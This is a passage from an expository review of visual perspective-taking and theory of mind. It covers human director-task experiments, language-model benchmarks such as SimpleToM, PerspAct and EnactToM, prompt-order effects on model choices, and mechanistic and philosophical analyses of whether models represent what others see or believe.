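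The 20 participants reached for the hidden object in 23% of such trials, and in 17% they picked it up and moved it. They never did so in control trials, where the hidden slot held something that did not fit the request, such as a toy monkey. Eye tracking showed that, on average, participants looked at the hidden candle about 0.6 seconds before they looked at the correct one, and took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the correct one than in control trials. Keysar and colleagues concluded that people sometimes interpret a request from their own point of view first, then correct themselves using what they know about the speaker's view.

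Participants probably knew what the director could see when they made these errors, because they had swapped roles with the director during practice. In a second experiment, 40 participants put the hidden objects in the slots themselves and still reached for them in 20% of trials. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* describes later work in which even giving the director a false belief about the hidden object did not reduce the errors.

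People make some of these errors even when no other person is involved. In *Error rate on the director's task*, Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017) ran three versions of the task online with different groups of adults. In the Level 1 version, opaque barriers hid some objects from a director, and participants made errors in 16.7% of the critical trials. In the Level 2 version, see-through red barriers changed the colours the director saw, and the error rate was 10.0%. The last version had no director, only a rule that excluded the objects behind barriers, and participants still made errors in 3.9% of trials. These errors must come from other demands of the task, such as remembering the rule or resisting the object that best fits the words.

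The rule version used the red barriers, so the Level 2 version is the fairer comparison. Nearly two fifths of that version's error rate remains when there is no director. Legg and colleagues also found no significant difference between the Level 1 and Level 2 versions. If people mainly failed at working out the director's view, the harder Level 2 judgement should have produced more errors. They seem to have more difficulty holding that view in mind and using it, or with the extra effort of working it out at all.

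Not every experiment has found more errors when a person is involved. In *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules*, Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020) asked adults to judge what colour an object would appear through a filter, without letting them see the result. The adults' answers leaned towards the object's true colour, except when they had to imagine how it looked to someone else.

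### Correct reports and wrong moves in models

Several studies have found that language models can report what another person sees or knows but fail to use that information. SimpleToM, a set of short stories by Yuling Gu and colleagues, tests separately whether a model knows what a character is aware of and whether it can predict what the character will do. For example, if a shopper picks up a sealed packet of food that has gone mouldy, a model might correctly answer that the shopper does not know about the mould, but still predict that the shopper will complain instead of paying. GPT-4o was much better at the awareness questions than at the prediction questions. Including a model's own answer about awareness in the prompt made its predictions 30 to 33 percentage points more accurate.

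Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, found a similar gap with a picture version of the Director Task. A partition hides one of three coloured blocks from a director, who asks the model to move the largest or smallest block. The hidden block fits the request best from the model's own view. Nine models from six companies answered three separate prompts about each of 12 scenes:

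| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Which blocks can the director see? | 71.3% |
| Which block should you move? | 12.0% |
| Both questions in order, scored on the move | 59.3% |

When asked only for the move, the models chose the hidden block 78% of the time and made 13 correct moves out of 108 (12.0%). Gemini 3.0 Pro made 12 of the correct moves, Claude Opus 4.7 made one, and the other seven models made none. When the models were first asked about the director's view, Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 0 to 12 correct moves and GPT-5.5 from 0 to 10, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.

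Zhang and colleagues also removed the partition, or moved the director to the model's side of the table. All seven models tested this way picked the right block in at least 11 of 12 scenes. This shows only that they could compare sizes and follow the instruction, because a model that ignored the director would also have been right. Adding a fourth block made little difference to results on the plain request. But when the models first had to report the director's view, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 10 correct moves to 5 with the extra block, perhaps because it had trouble keeping track of more blocks.

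### When asking makes the move worse

Zhang and colleagues could measure how asking for the report affected the move because they also asked for the move alone. Many tests combine both requests in a single prompt and count a correct report with a wrong move as a failure to use the partner's perspective. This scoring assumes that asking for the report does not affect the move.

Guo and colleagues tested the assumption using the computer-drawn scenes in which most newer models had correctly listed the blocks a director could see. In every scene, a partition hides the largest block from the director. The model is told that the director says "move the largest block" and is asked for the number of the block it will move. The right answer is the largest block the director can see. One version of the prompt first asks which blocks the director can see, and the other is identical except that it omits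 this question. Each model answered each version 800 times.

The table shows how often each model chose the hidden block. In the last column, the prompt also stated that the director does not know about the hidden block and is not referring to it.

| Model | Without the question | With the question | With the question and the added statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
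| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 0.3% | Not tested |

The question led six GPT models to choose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often, and Qwen3.8-27B to choose it 17 points more often. It had no detectable effect on Grok 4.6 or Muse Glimmer-30B.

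GPT-5.6 Terra's results show that a test with only one version can mislead. Without the question, the model chose the right block in 91% of replies, so it could use the director's view without a reminder. With the question, it listed the visible blocks correctly about nine times out of ten, then chose the hidden block about as often. That version alone would suggest that the model identified the director's view but did not use it.

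#### Ruling out simpler explanations

To test whether any extra question disrupts the answer that follows, Guo and colleagues asked five of the GPT models how many blocks were on the table instead of which ones the director could see. How often the models chose the hidden block changed by at most 5.4 points.

Asking about visibility first raised choices of the hidden block by 49 to 88 points in three models when the second question was which block the model would move. In the same models, it raised them by at most 3.6 points when the second question was "Which number does the director mean?" This counts against another possible explanation, that the visibility question draws attention to the hidden block, because that should cause errors whatever the model has to do next. The models reported what the director could see about as accurately in both cases, so the request to move a block did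 not make them worse at judging visibility.

Another possibility is that "the largest block" meant the block with the largest number painted on it. This cannot explain the effect, because the effect was just as clear in scenes where the hidden block did not have the largest number.

Including the director's view in the prompt does not produce the full effect either. In four models, the question raised choices of the hidden block by 28 to 87 points more than a sentence listing the visible blocks did. In three GPT models, the effect remained when the question came after the request to move, or when the model answered it in an earlier turn.

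#### How the models interpret the request

Guo and colleagues propose that asking about the director's view first changes how the models interpret the next request. They may then take a question about which block "you" will move to be about their own view. People do something similar in surveys. If an interviewer introduces two questions together, one about respondents' relationships and one about their lives as a whole, respondents tend to leave their relationships out of the second answer because they have already covered them.

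In the reasoning it wrote before answering, Qwen3.8-27B took "the largest block" to mean the largest in its own view in 39% of cases with the question and 12% without it. Its choices of the hidden block also had different causes in the two conditions. With the question, it chose the hidden block 334 times, and in 318 of these it had reasoned that the director could not see the block. Without the question, it chose the hidden block 199 times, and in 114 of these it had wrongly reasoned that the director could see it. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but here it fits the pattern of choices.

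The GPT models did not show their reasoning, so the researchers changed the wording of the request. Asking "Which number does the director want you to move?" reduced choices of the hidden block by 12 to 76 points. Asking "Which number is on the block that you will move?" increased them by 4 to 31 points in four of the six models.

A model might also reason that the director knows about the hidden block without being able to see it, perhaps from having looked at the table earlier, which the prompt did not rule out. When GPT-5.6 Terra was first asked which blocks the director *knew* were on the table, its choices of the hidden block fell from 92% to 6%. For Terra and two other models, the results therefore do not show whether the question changed how they read the request or what they thought the director knew. The remaining three GPT models still chose the hidden block in 36 to 47% of the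 replies where they had just left it off the list of blocks the director knew about, so a belief that the director knew about it cannot explain those choices.

#### Stating what the director knows

Without the added statement, the six GPT models correctly reported what the director could see but still chose the hidden block in 11 to 83% of replies. With it, every model did so in fewer than 1%. Neither half of the statement worked as well alone. When the prompt stated only that the director did not know about the hidden block, GPT-5.6 Luna still gave this pair of answers 16% of the time.

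With the statement, the models no longer have to infer what the director's words refer to, which is part of what the test might be expected to measure. But the statement also makes their task more like the human one. Participants in the 2000 experiment knew that the director was working from a photograph in which the hidden slots were blocked too, so it was clear that only objects both people could see were part of the game.

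The statement did not remove every error. The six GPT models chose the correct block in 53 to 96% of replies, and in most of their remaining errors they chose a visible block with a larger number painted on it. Muse Glimmer-30B still chose the hidden block 18% of the time, always after wrongly listing it as visible, so these errors came from misjudging visibility.

Not every model is confused by the request. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the study, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies even with the question and without the statement. Guo and colleagues never tested it without the question, but the question can account for at most those two replies. Under each of the other wordings they tried, the model chose the hidden block at most four times in 800.

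It is unclear why asking helped in Zhang's test and hurt in Guo's. The two tests used different scenes, labels and wording. Zhang's models also answered without step-by-step reasoning, so writing down the director's view may have added a step they would otherwise have skipped. Guo's models reasoned before answering in every condition and had less to gain from the extra step.

### When the agent has to look around and ask

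In the picture tests, the model sees every block and makes one choice. *PerspAct* (Patania, Annese and colleagues, 2025) and the related study *Who Sees What?* (Annese, Patania and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model only part of the scene and let it act over several steps. Both used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. It played a matcher that had to fetch an object for a director in a simulated household. The matcher could see only nearby places, and it could move, open containers, take an object or ask the director a question. It received its observations as text, so it did not have to interpret pictures.

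The studies used the same seven scenarios, usually with a target and a similar wrong object, such as two ties of different colours. The table shows how often the matcher's first pick was correct in five trials, when it wrote out its reasoning before each action and had no examples to follow.

| Scenario | What the agents can see | What the matcher needs to do | Correct in *PerspAct* | Correct in *Who Sees What?* |
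|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Both see both objects | Follow a request that names the target | 5 | 5 |
| Perspective | The matcher sees both, the director only the target | Pick the object the director can see | 5 | 5 |
| Near | Both see both, and the target is closer to the matcher | Ask which one | 5 | 5 |
| Far | Both see both, and the wrong object is closer to the matcher | Ask which one | 0 | 1 |
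| Hidden | Only the director sees the target, and there is no wrong object | Search or ask | 5 | 5 |
| Distractor | The matcher sees only the wrong object, the director only the target | Realise that the director cannot mean the visible object, then search | 2 | 2 |
| Not That | The matcher sees only the wrong object, the director sees both | Ask | 0 | 0 |

The matcher would produce most of these results if it took the nearest object that fit, and searched or asked when nothing did. This rule gives the right answer in Near and the wrong one in Far, although the matcher has the same information about the director's view in both. In *Who Sees What?*, the matcher asked no questions in Near, so its successes there were luck. In *PerspAct*, it averaged one question per trial in Near, so the director's answers may have guided its picks. In Far, it asked questions in both studies, but its first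 pick was wrong in nine of the ten trials. In Not That, the matcher cannot know that another suitable object exists, so Patania and colleagues accept that taking the visible one may be reasonable.

The Perspective scenario is closest to the original Director Task, and the matcher succeeded every time. In *PerspAct*, it asked the director one question per trial on average, and the replies may have given it the answer. In *Who Sees What?*, it picked the right object immediately without asking. This is some evidence of Level 1 perspective-taking, although each study used only one layout, and a preference for a particular position would have given the same result.

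Distractor is the only scenario where the matcher clearly failed to use the director's view. If the matcher had considered that the director could not see the object in front of the matcher, it would have had a reason to look elsewhere. The failure also involves exploration, because the matcher had to imagine that a suitable object might be somewhere it had not looked. Poor memory probably did not cause these errors, since in most trials the matcher had to remember very little before its first pick.

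Writing out its reasoning hardly helped the matcher. Its first pick was wrong in three of the five Distractor trials with this step and in all five without it, and its first picks in the other scenarios were the same either way. The abstract of *PerspAct* describes a significant improvement, but first picks improved in only two trials.

Annese and colleagues tried to teach the matcher better strategies by example. They used a planning program to solve the other six scenarios and had a language model write a reason for each step. Some examples showed the shortest route to the target, others showed how to gain useful information, and others compared the best action with the alternatives. None of the three kinds consistently improved the matcher's first picks. The best set reduced the average number of steps from 3.11 to 2.97, while the planner needed 2.14.

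They suggest that the matcher acted as if questions had almost no downside, and that the examples did not explain when a question was worth asking. They also list Hidden among the scenarios where accuracy dropped, but in their results the first pick in that scenario was correct every time.

### Teams with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of language-model agents in a simulated three-dimensional house. The benchmark has 300 tasks, nearly all for two or three agents. Each agent can enter only some rooms, knows things the others do not, and can send a limited number of messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another agent can reach that cabinet.

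The tasks are mostly about what partners know, either from observing it or from a message. *K*_b(*p*) means that agent b knows fact *p*, and *K*_a(*K*_b(*p*)) means that agent a knows that b knows it. The team succeeds if all the objects are in the required state at the end. The researchers then ask each agent a separate question about what another agent knows or believes, such as what state the other agent thinks the fridge is in.

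Half the tasks are in a standard set and half are in a hard set. An AI agent generated both sets using example tasks, most of which current models had failed. The examples for the hard set included a larger share of failed tasks. The table shows average success over three runs.

| Model | Standard: tasks | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
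| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three runs, although the models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what partners know but cannot reliably act on it. However, the lack of tasks completed in all three runs adds little to the average success rates. If all tasks were equally difficult and the runs independent, a model with an 8% success rate would complete the same task in all three runs less than once in 1,000 tasks. The percentages also correspond to about 40 tasks per set, not the full 150.

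The same gap does not appear in the standard set, where both Gemini models did better on the tasks than on the belief questions and GPT-5.4 scored the same on both. All seven models also scored higher on belief questions in the hard set than in the standard one, so those questions seem to have become easier even though the tasks were harder for most models. A model can also fail a task at any of many steps, whereas a belief question needs only an answer. A difference between the two scores is therefore weak evidence that a model specifically cannot use beliefs.

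The benchmark controls for failures to navigate and handle objects. Before accepting a task, the researchers ran it with all agents' private information shared with the whole team, and rejected it if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were physically impossible. Sharing the information resembles giving a reward-trained agent the correct visibility judgement. But it also removes most of the need to plan messages, so the check does not separate poor planning from a poor understanding of what partners know.

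Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and classified 37 as breakdowns in coordination over who knew what. In seven, an agent held back a fact until its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In one of these, the partners learned the number of the right cabinet only after they had put the object in the wrong place and used up their messages. In eight, an agent did its part but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know had found out. In four, agents wasted scarce messages on the wrong recipient or on unimportant facts. In others, agents repeatedly asked a partner to act in a room it could not enter, or mishandled private goals they had alongside the shared one.

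Several of these failures could just as well be problems of planning or memory. An agent may know that its partner lacks a fact but send the fact too late because it did not plan ahead. An agent that keeps sending a partner to a forbidden room may have forgotten the restriction or never taken it into account. Asking the belief questions just before each decision would help separate these cases, but the benchmark includes them only at the end. Given Guo's results, this test would also need matching runs without the questions, in case asking them changes what the agents do next.

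## Whether tracking sight amounts to theory of mind

Researchers may agree on what an agent did in one of these tests but still disagree about whether it has a theory of mind, because they differ on what a theory of mind requires.

On a functional view, an agent has theory of mind to the extent that it reliably uses what others see and know. Juneja and colleagues, for example, describe their household tasks as a benchmark for "functional theory of mind". Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), who edited the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, treat the engineering version of this view as an open question, asking whether performance is enough if the system is reliable and people can interpret how it works.

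On a causal-model view, an agent has theory of mind only if it uses a single model of how mental states produce behaviour both to predict actions and to explain them. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) takes this view and argues that a system can be good at social tasks without such a model.

Others require theory of mind to appear unprompted and outside the tasks an agent was trained on. In *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024) accept that answering questions about other minds is useful, but argue that an agent with adult human social abilities would also think about other minds without being prompted. They suspect that building agents to respond to prompts makes them generalise badly.

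### What counts as representing that another sees

The philosopher Ben Phillips, in *The evolution and development of visual perspective taking*, starts from what he calls a direct line of gaze, an unobstructed line from someone's eyes to an object. This is a purely geometric relation. A blind person facing an apple has a direct line of gaze to it but does not see it. Phillips describes three ways in which an animal's understanding of seeing could go beyond the line:

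| Conception | What the animal understands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Headlamp | A direct line of gaze affects an agent's intentions and emotions, and so its behaviour | A rival with a clear view of food will try to take it |
| Stage lights | An agent can have a clear view of several things and attend to some more than others | A person scanning a crowd may miss a friend in plain view |
| Seeing-as | An agent sees things as having certain features | A blue object looks green to someone behind a yellow filter |

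The headlamp conception corresponds to Level 1 perspective-taking, and seeing-as corresponds to Level 2. Phillips finds no evidence that infants or animals have the stage-lights conception, because researchers have not run suitable tests.

To decide which of these an animal represents, Phillips looks at what it can tell apart. He imagines training his cat to raise a paw at a mobile phone, then finding that it does the same for anything of that shape. He would then have no reason to say that the cat represents phones. Similarly, if an animal cannot distinguish seeing from a simpler relation that usually goes with it, there is no reason to say that it represents seeing. If it can distinguish them, that is some evidence that it does, and the more flexible the ability, the stronger the evidence.

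Some theories of mental content are more permissive. Certain bacteria contain magnets that steer them towards water with little oxygen. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that the magnets represent the direction of less oxygen, because their biological function is to get the bacteria there. On a theory of this kind, a state that responds only to lines of gaze could represent seeing, if animals have that state because tracking what others see helped their ancestors.

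The two approaches lead to different conclusions about the competitive-feeding agents of Labash and colleagues, whose ability the researchers called "level 0". Training strengthened whatever internal state tracked the dominant's visual field, because that state brought rewards. Under a theory based on function, the state could therefore count as representing what the dominant sees. Phillips's test provides no reason to count it that way. The agent never met a dominant that faced the food without seeing it, so its choices fit "the food is in front of the dominant" as well as they fit "the dominant sees the food". The dominant also never moved, so the agent could not learn that seeing food leads a rival to take it, which is the core of the headlamp conception.

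The case for theory of mind is stronger for ToMnet because it learned to connect what an agent could see with what the agent would do next, though only for simple square visual fields.

Phillips also uses the headlamp conception to answer the objection that chimpanzees follow behaviour rules about gaze. That conception requires only that a chimpanzee understand one of the effects of seeing, which it does if it predicts what a rival will do from the rival's line of gaze. He agrees that the rule "avoid food that a dominant is looking at" would fall short, but thinks a 2016 experiment by Schmelz and Call ruled it out. His reply will not satisfy critics who want evidence that the animal represents something inside the rival's mind. They and Phillips can accept the same data and still disagree about how much "seeing" implies.

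### Whether one model links beliefs, desires and actions

Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o for three properties that they think any theory of mind must have, whether or not it matches the human one. It should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It should be abstract, working the same way when only superficial details of a situation change. And it should be consistent, so that the mental states it infers from an action would lead it to predict that action.

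The test of coherence used prompts about a character standing next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container held apples, oranges or both. The prompt gave the contents, the character's beliefs about them and which fruits he liked, then asked which container he would open. There were 243 prompts, one for each combination of 9 possible contents, 9 possible beliefs and 3 possible desires. GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning that used beliefs, desires and distance, and less well with versions that left some of these out.

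However, the right answer is usually the box. The character cannot see the actual contents, so they make no difference, which leaves 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. Walking to the basket makes sense only if he thinks the box holds only fruit he dislikes and the basket holds some he likes. This is true of 4 combinations, so a model that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o did better, since it correctly chose the basket in some cases.

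To test abstraction, the researchers turned every prompt into one about a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and the character has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both. The cost is now waiting instead of walking. They compared GPT-4o's answers to matching prompts in the two settings:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the settings |
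|---|---|
| Beliefs, given desires and the action | 0.78 |
| The action, given beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| Beliefs and desires, given the action | 0.39 |
| Desires, given beliefs and the action | 0.18 |

Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations close to 1, and conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract model of minds. But a correlation of 0.48 can occur even when most answers match. Suppose a model gave the right answer for all 27 combinations in the fruit setting, but at the festival missed three of the four in which the character should wait for the later film. Its answers would match for 24 of the 27 combinations (89%), but the correlation would be 0.47. The few mismatches would still matter, since these are the combinations in which beliefs and desires override convenience. It is also unclear how well people would do, since Muchovej and colleagues give no human results for the same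 prompts, and someone might feel differently about walking 50 steps for an apple and waiting an hour and a half for a film.

The consistency test checks whether GPT-4o's explanation of an action would lead it to predict that action. Suppose a character who likes only apples walks to the basket, and the model infers that he believes there are apples in the box. If it then predicts that a person with this belief would open the box, its explanation fails to account for his walking to the basket. GPT-4o's scores on this test were not near-perfect in either setting. Nor were they near-perfect on a stricter test, which compared its inferences with those that follow mathematically from its own predictions. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but scores below near-perfect do not show that.

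They tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They expect other language models to perform similarly, but their data cannot show whether models from late 2026 do.

The prompts also state what the character believes, so the model never has to infer belief from sight. A model could judge perfectly what people see and still have no consistent account of how their beliefs and desires lead to action. Success on a visibility test is therefore not evidence of a causal model of minds. It is not clear that chimpanzees have such a model either. Muchovej and colleagues point out that debates about primates concern which mental states the animals can represent, not whether their understanding is coherent, abstract and consistent.

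### How a language model gets from seeing to believing

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how three language models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, internally use what a character can see to work out what that character believes. In one story, Carla fills an opaque cup with beer and Bob fills an opaque bottle with coffee. The story then states whether each can observe the other's actions. When asked what Carla believes the bottle contains, the model should answer "coffee" if she can observe Bob and "unknown" if she cannot. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered correctly about 92% of the time in stories that stated whether the characters could observe each other.

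The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in 80 layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, a long list of numbers that holds what the model has computed about that token so far. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head compares a pattern at the later token with patterns at the earlier ones, and copies mostly from the best match.

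Prakash and colleagues found that the model relies on a procedure they call a lookback, which works rather like a cloakroom ticket. The model puts one copy of a label next to some stored information and another copy at a later point in the text. When it needs the information, an attention head matches the two copies and fetches it. If Carla can observe Bob, the steps are roughly these:

1. In layers 10 to 23, the model forms a visibility marker at the sentence stating that Carla can observe Bob.
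2. One copy of the marker stays at that sentence, and another goes to the tokens of the question.
3. Between layers 24 and 31, attention heads match the copies and bring information about Bob to the question.
4. The model uses this to find the drink that belongs with Bob and the bottle. At first it represents the drink only by its place in the story, as the second of the two drinks.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, another lookback turns "the second drink" into the word "coffee".

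To test this account, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on two stories and moved vectors from one run into the other. In one example, Carla cannot observe Bob pouring coffee in the original story, so the model outputs "unknown". In the donor story, she can observe him and he pours water. If the transplanted vectors had contained the donor story's answer, the model would have output "water". Instead it output "coffee", the drink in the original story. The transplant had changed whether Carla could observe Bob, and the model computed her belief from that.

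The effect depended on which vectors they replaced:

| Vectors replaced | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Those of the sentences about who can observe whom | 10 to 23 |
| Those of the question and answer | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Replacing only one set had no effect between layers 24 and 31, as expected with a lookback. Replacing one set in these layers changes only one copy of the marker, so the two copies no longer match unless the other set is also replaced.

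This is better evidence than a successful probe, because the researchers predicted a specific new answer and got it. In these stories, the model uses information about who can observe whom to work out what a character believes. But it does not have to judge what anyone can see, because the story states who can observe whom. The instructions also state that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action. The experiment therefore shows how the model applies a rule about seeing, but not whether it would apply the rule without instructions or recognise from a picture that someone's view is blocked.

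Part of the mechanism is also uncertain. Prakash and colleagues think that step 3 fetches a label for Bob as one of the two characters, but stories with only two characters cannot confirm this. When they added a third character, object and drink, none of the three models reliably answered the questions that depended on visibility. In a different set of stories, they found preliminary evidence of similar lookbacks, but the model stored some of the information in a different part of its vectors. On the causal-model view, it would matter whether the model learned one general procedure or several separate but similar ones.

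Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, used probes to compare how models of different sizes represent beliefs. They added control tasks to check that the probes were not succeeding for irrelevant reasons. A common control is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those just as well, its success is weak evidence about the network. They concluded that the belief representations were real, and better in larger models and in models trained further after the initial stage, but sensitive to how the prompt was worded. Editing the models' internal activity corrected some wrong answers. This shows that the activity can affect the output, but not that the unedited model was using a belief, since an edit can also push a model towards the right answer directly.

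### Beliefs and outdated photographs

Suppose someone photographs a cup on a table and then moves the cup to a shelf. The photograph still shows it on the table, much as a person who missed the move still believes it is there. To answer questions about the photograph, an agent must keep the old scene separate from the present one, but it does not need to understand minds.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, compared how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct handles a person's belief and a photograph. Prakash and colleagues also studied this model. A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an earlier representation differed from the current state of the world, and these heads affected the answer in both cases. A separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. Sahin concludes that the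 model reused a general mechanism for comparing representations with reality, rather than memorising the stories or using machinery specific to minds.

A correct answer about a false belief, even with a known mechanism behind it, is therefore not evidence of a mechanism specialised for minds. On a functional view, this does not count against theory of mind, because a general mechanism can track beliefs as reliably as a specialised one. On the causal-model view, the shared heads could be one part of a theory of mind, but the model would also need to represent how people act on their beliefs to get what they want, which photographs do not do.

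Shared heads also do not rule out specialised ones elsewhere in the network. Researchers could look for components whose removal harms answers about beliefs but not about photographs. They could test the visibility marker in a similar way, by comparing "Bob can observe Carla's actions" with "the camera can record Carla's actions". If both produce the same kind of marker, it represents access to information in general rather than seeing in particular.

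### Taking another's view without a prompt

Gurney and colleagues point out that the standard false-belief test is itself a prompt, because asking a child where a character will look for an object tells the child that the character's behaviour matters and which answers are acceptable. Spontaneous theory of mind would be more like noticing that someone is searching for something and offering to help.

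They argue that training can also act as a prompt. ToMnet learned only to predict what agents would do, so it makes that prediction whatever it observes. Similarly, the reward in competitive feeding prompts the subordinate to consider what the dominant can see in every episode. No one asks the subordinate a question, but the reward is its only reason to pay attention to the dominant. These agents therefore do not show spontaneous perspective-taking, however well they perform.

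Vision-language models are a better test because most of them had no training on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that models rarely moved the right block unless they first had to report what the director could see, so the models had some of the ability but seldom used it unprompted. Guo and colleagues found the opposite in several newer models, which usually chose correctly unless asked about the director's view. How a model performs when asked about visibility therefore does not show whether it considers other views on its own. Even without the question, a director behind a partition is a strong hint that the director's view matters.

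An ability that works outside familiar tasks should also work when a familiar story changes slightly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 example by the psychologist Tomer Ullman. In the original story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many stories like the original but often failed the altered versions, answering as if the character still had a false belief. In the transparent-bag story, it failed to account for what the character could see, which is a Level 1 error. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but the example shows how a model can answer a question about belief correctly without accounting for sight.

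Spontaneous perspective-taking is hard to demonstrate even in people. In the dot task, adults see dots on the walls of a room with a human figure in it. They respond faster when the figure has the same dots in view as they do, even when asked only about their own view. This could be spontaneous perspective-taking, but the figure may just direct attention to one side, since an arrow in its place has the same effect and a rectangle does not. Gurney and colleagues conclude that no widely accepted test of theory of mind is free of such problems. The same objection would apply to an artificial agent that responded to another's gaze unprompted.

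### Tracking knowledge instead of belief

A chimpanzee or an artificial agent that is good at judging what others can see may still fail to predict what a rival with a false belief will do. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, argue that this failure can result from a sensible strategy. An observer usually needs to know where the food is anyway, so to predict a rival it can add a simple tag recording whether the rival knows the location too. Representing the rival's belief would require storing a second location, which is usually the same as the first.

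Their mathematical model has an actor, an observer and three boxes. An item goes into a random box, *B*, and the actor sees this with probability 0.2. With probability 0.05, the item then moves, unseen by the actor, to a randomly chosen box, which may be the same one. The actor looks for the item, and the observer predicts which box the actor will choose. The observer always knows the item's current location, *S*. It also sees the other relevant events, *X*, but can keep only a compressed record of them, *Z*. The best way of compressing them maximises

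*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *S*), subject to *I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *C*

where *Y* is the box the actor chooses. The first term measures how much the record improves the prediction for an observer that already knows *S*. The second measures how much information the record contains, which cannot exceed the observer's capacity, *C*.

With these probabilities, a record of what the actor believes (nothing, or that the item is in box 1, 2 or 3) takes 1.04 bits on average. A record of whether the actor knows where the item is takes 0.70 bits. The cheaper record leads to worse predictions only when the actor saw the item placed and then missed a move, which happens in 1% of episodes. When capacity is low, the best strategy is to track knowledge:

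| Case | What happened | Where the actor will probably go | What a low-capacity observer predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The actor saw the item placed, and it stayed there | To the item | To the item |
| Ignorance | The actor did not see the item placed | Any box | Any box |
| False belief | The actor saw the item placed but missed its move to another box | To the first box | Almost any box equally |
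| Belief true by luck | The actor saw the item placed but missed its removal and return to the same box | To the item | Almost any box equally |

The last row shows the difference most clearly. Once the item moves unseen, the low-capacity observer stops treating the actor as knowing where it is, and does not start again when the item is put back. Quillien and Taylor-Davies report that chimpanzees and rhesus macaques make the same mistake. Their model fits young children less well, because children tend to predict that the actor will go to the item's real location, while the low-capacity observer is almost undecided. Observers with more capacity pass all four tests. When unseen moves are rare, these observers track knowledge by default and record the content of a belief only when they need it.

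Failing a false-belief test is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no theory of mind at all. The agent may attribute knowledge and ignorance, which are also mental states, and avoid the extra work of representing beliefs. But the tag does not prove that it attributes knowledge. "The rival knows where the food is" and "the rival had a clear line to the food when it last moved" can lead to the same predictions, so the behaviour-rule objection applies to knowledge as well as to sight.

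The advantage of tracking knowledge also depends on the observer's surroundings. In the model, it disappears when false beliefs are common or when the observer has to use capacity to find out where the item is. This matters for artificial agents because their designers choose what they encounter in training. The Standoff networks that failed with new kinds of rivals had been trained only with fully informed ones, where even the small amount of capacity needed for the knowledge tag would have been wasted.
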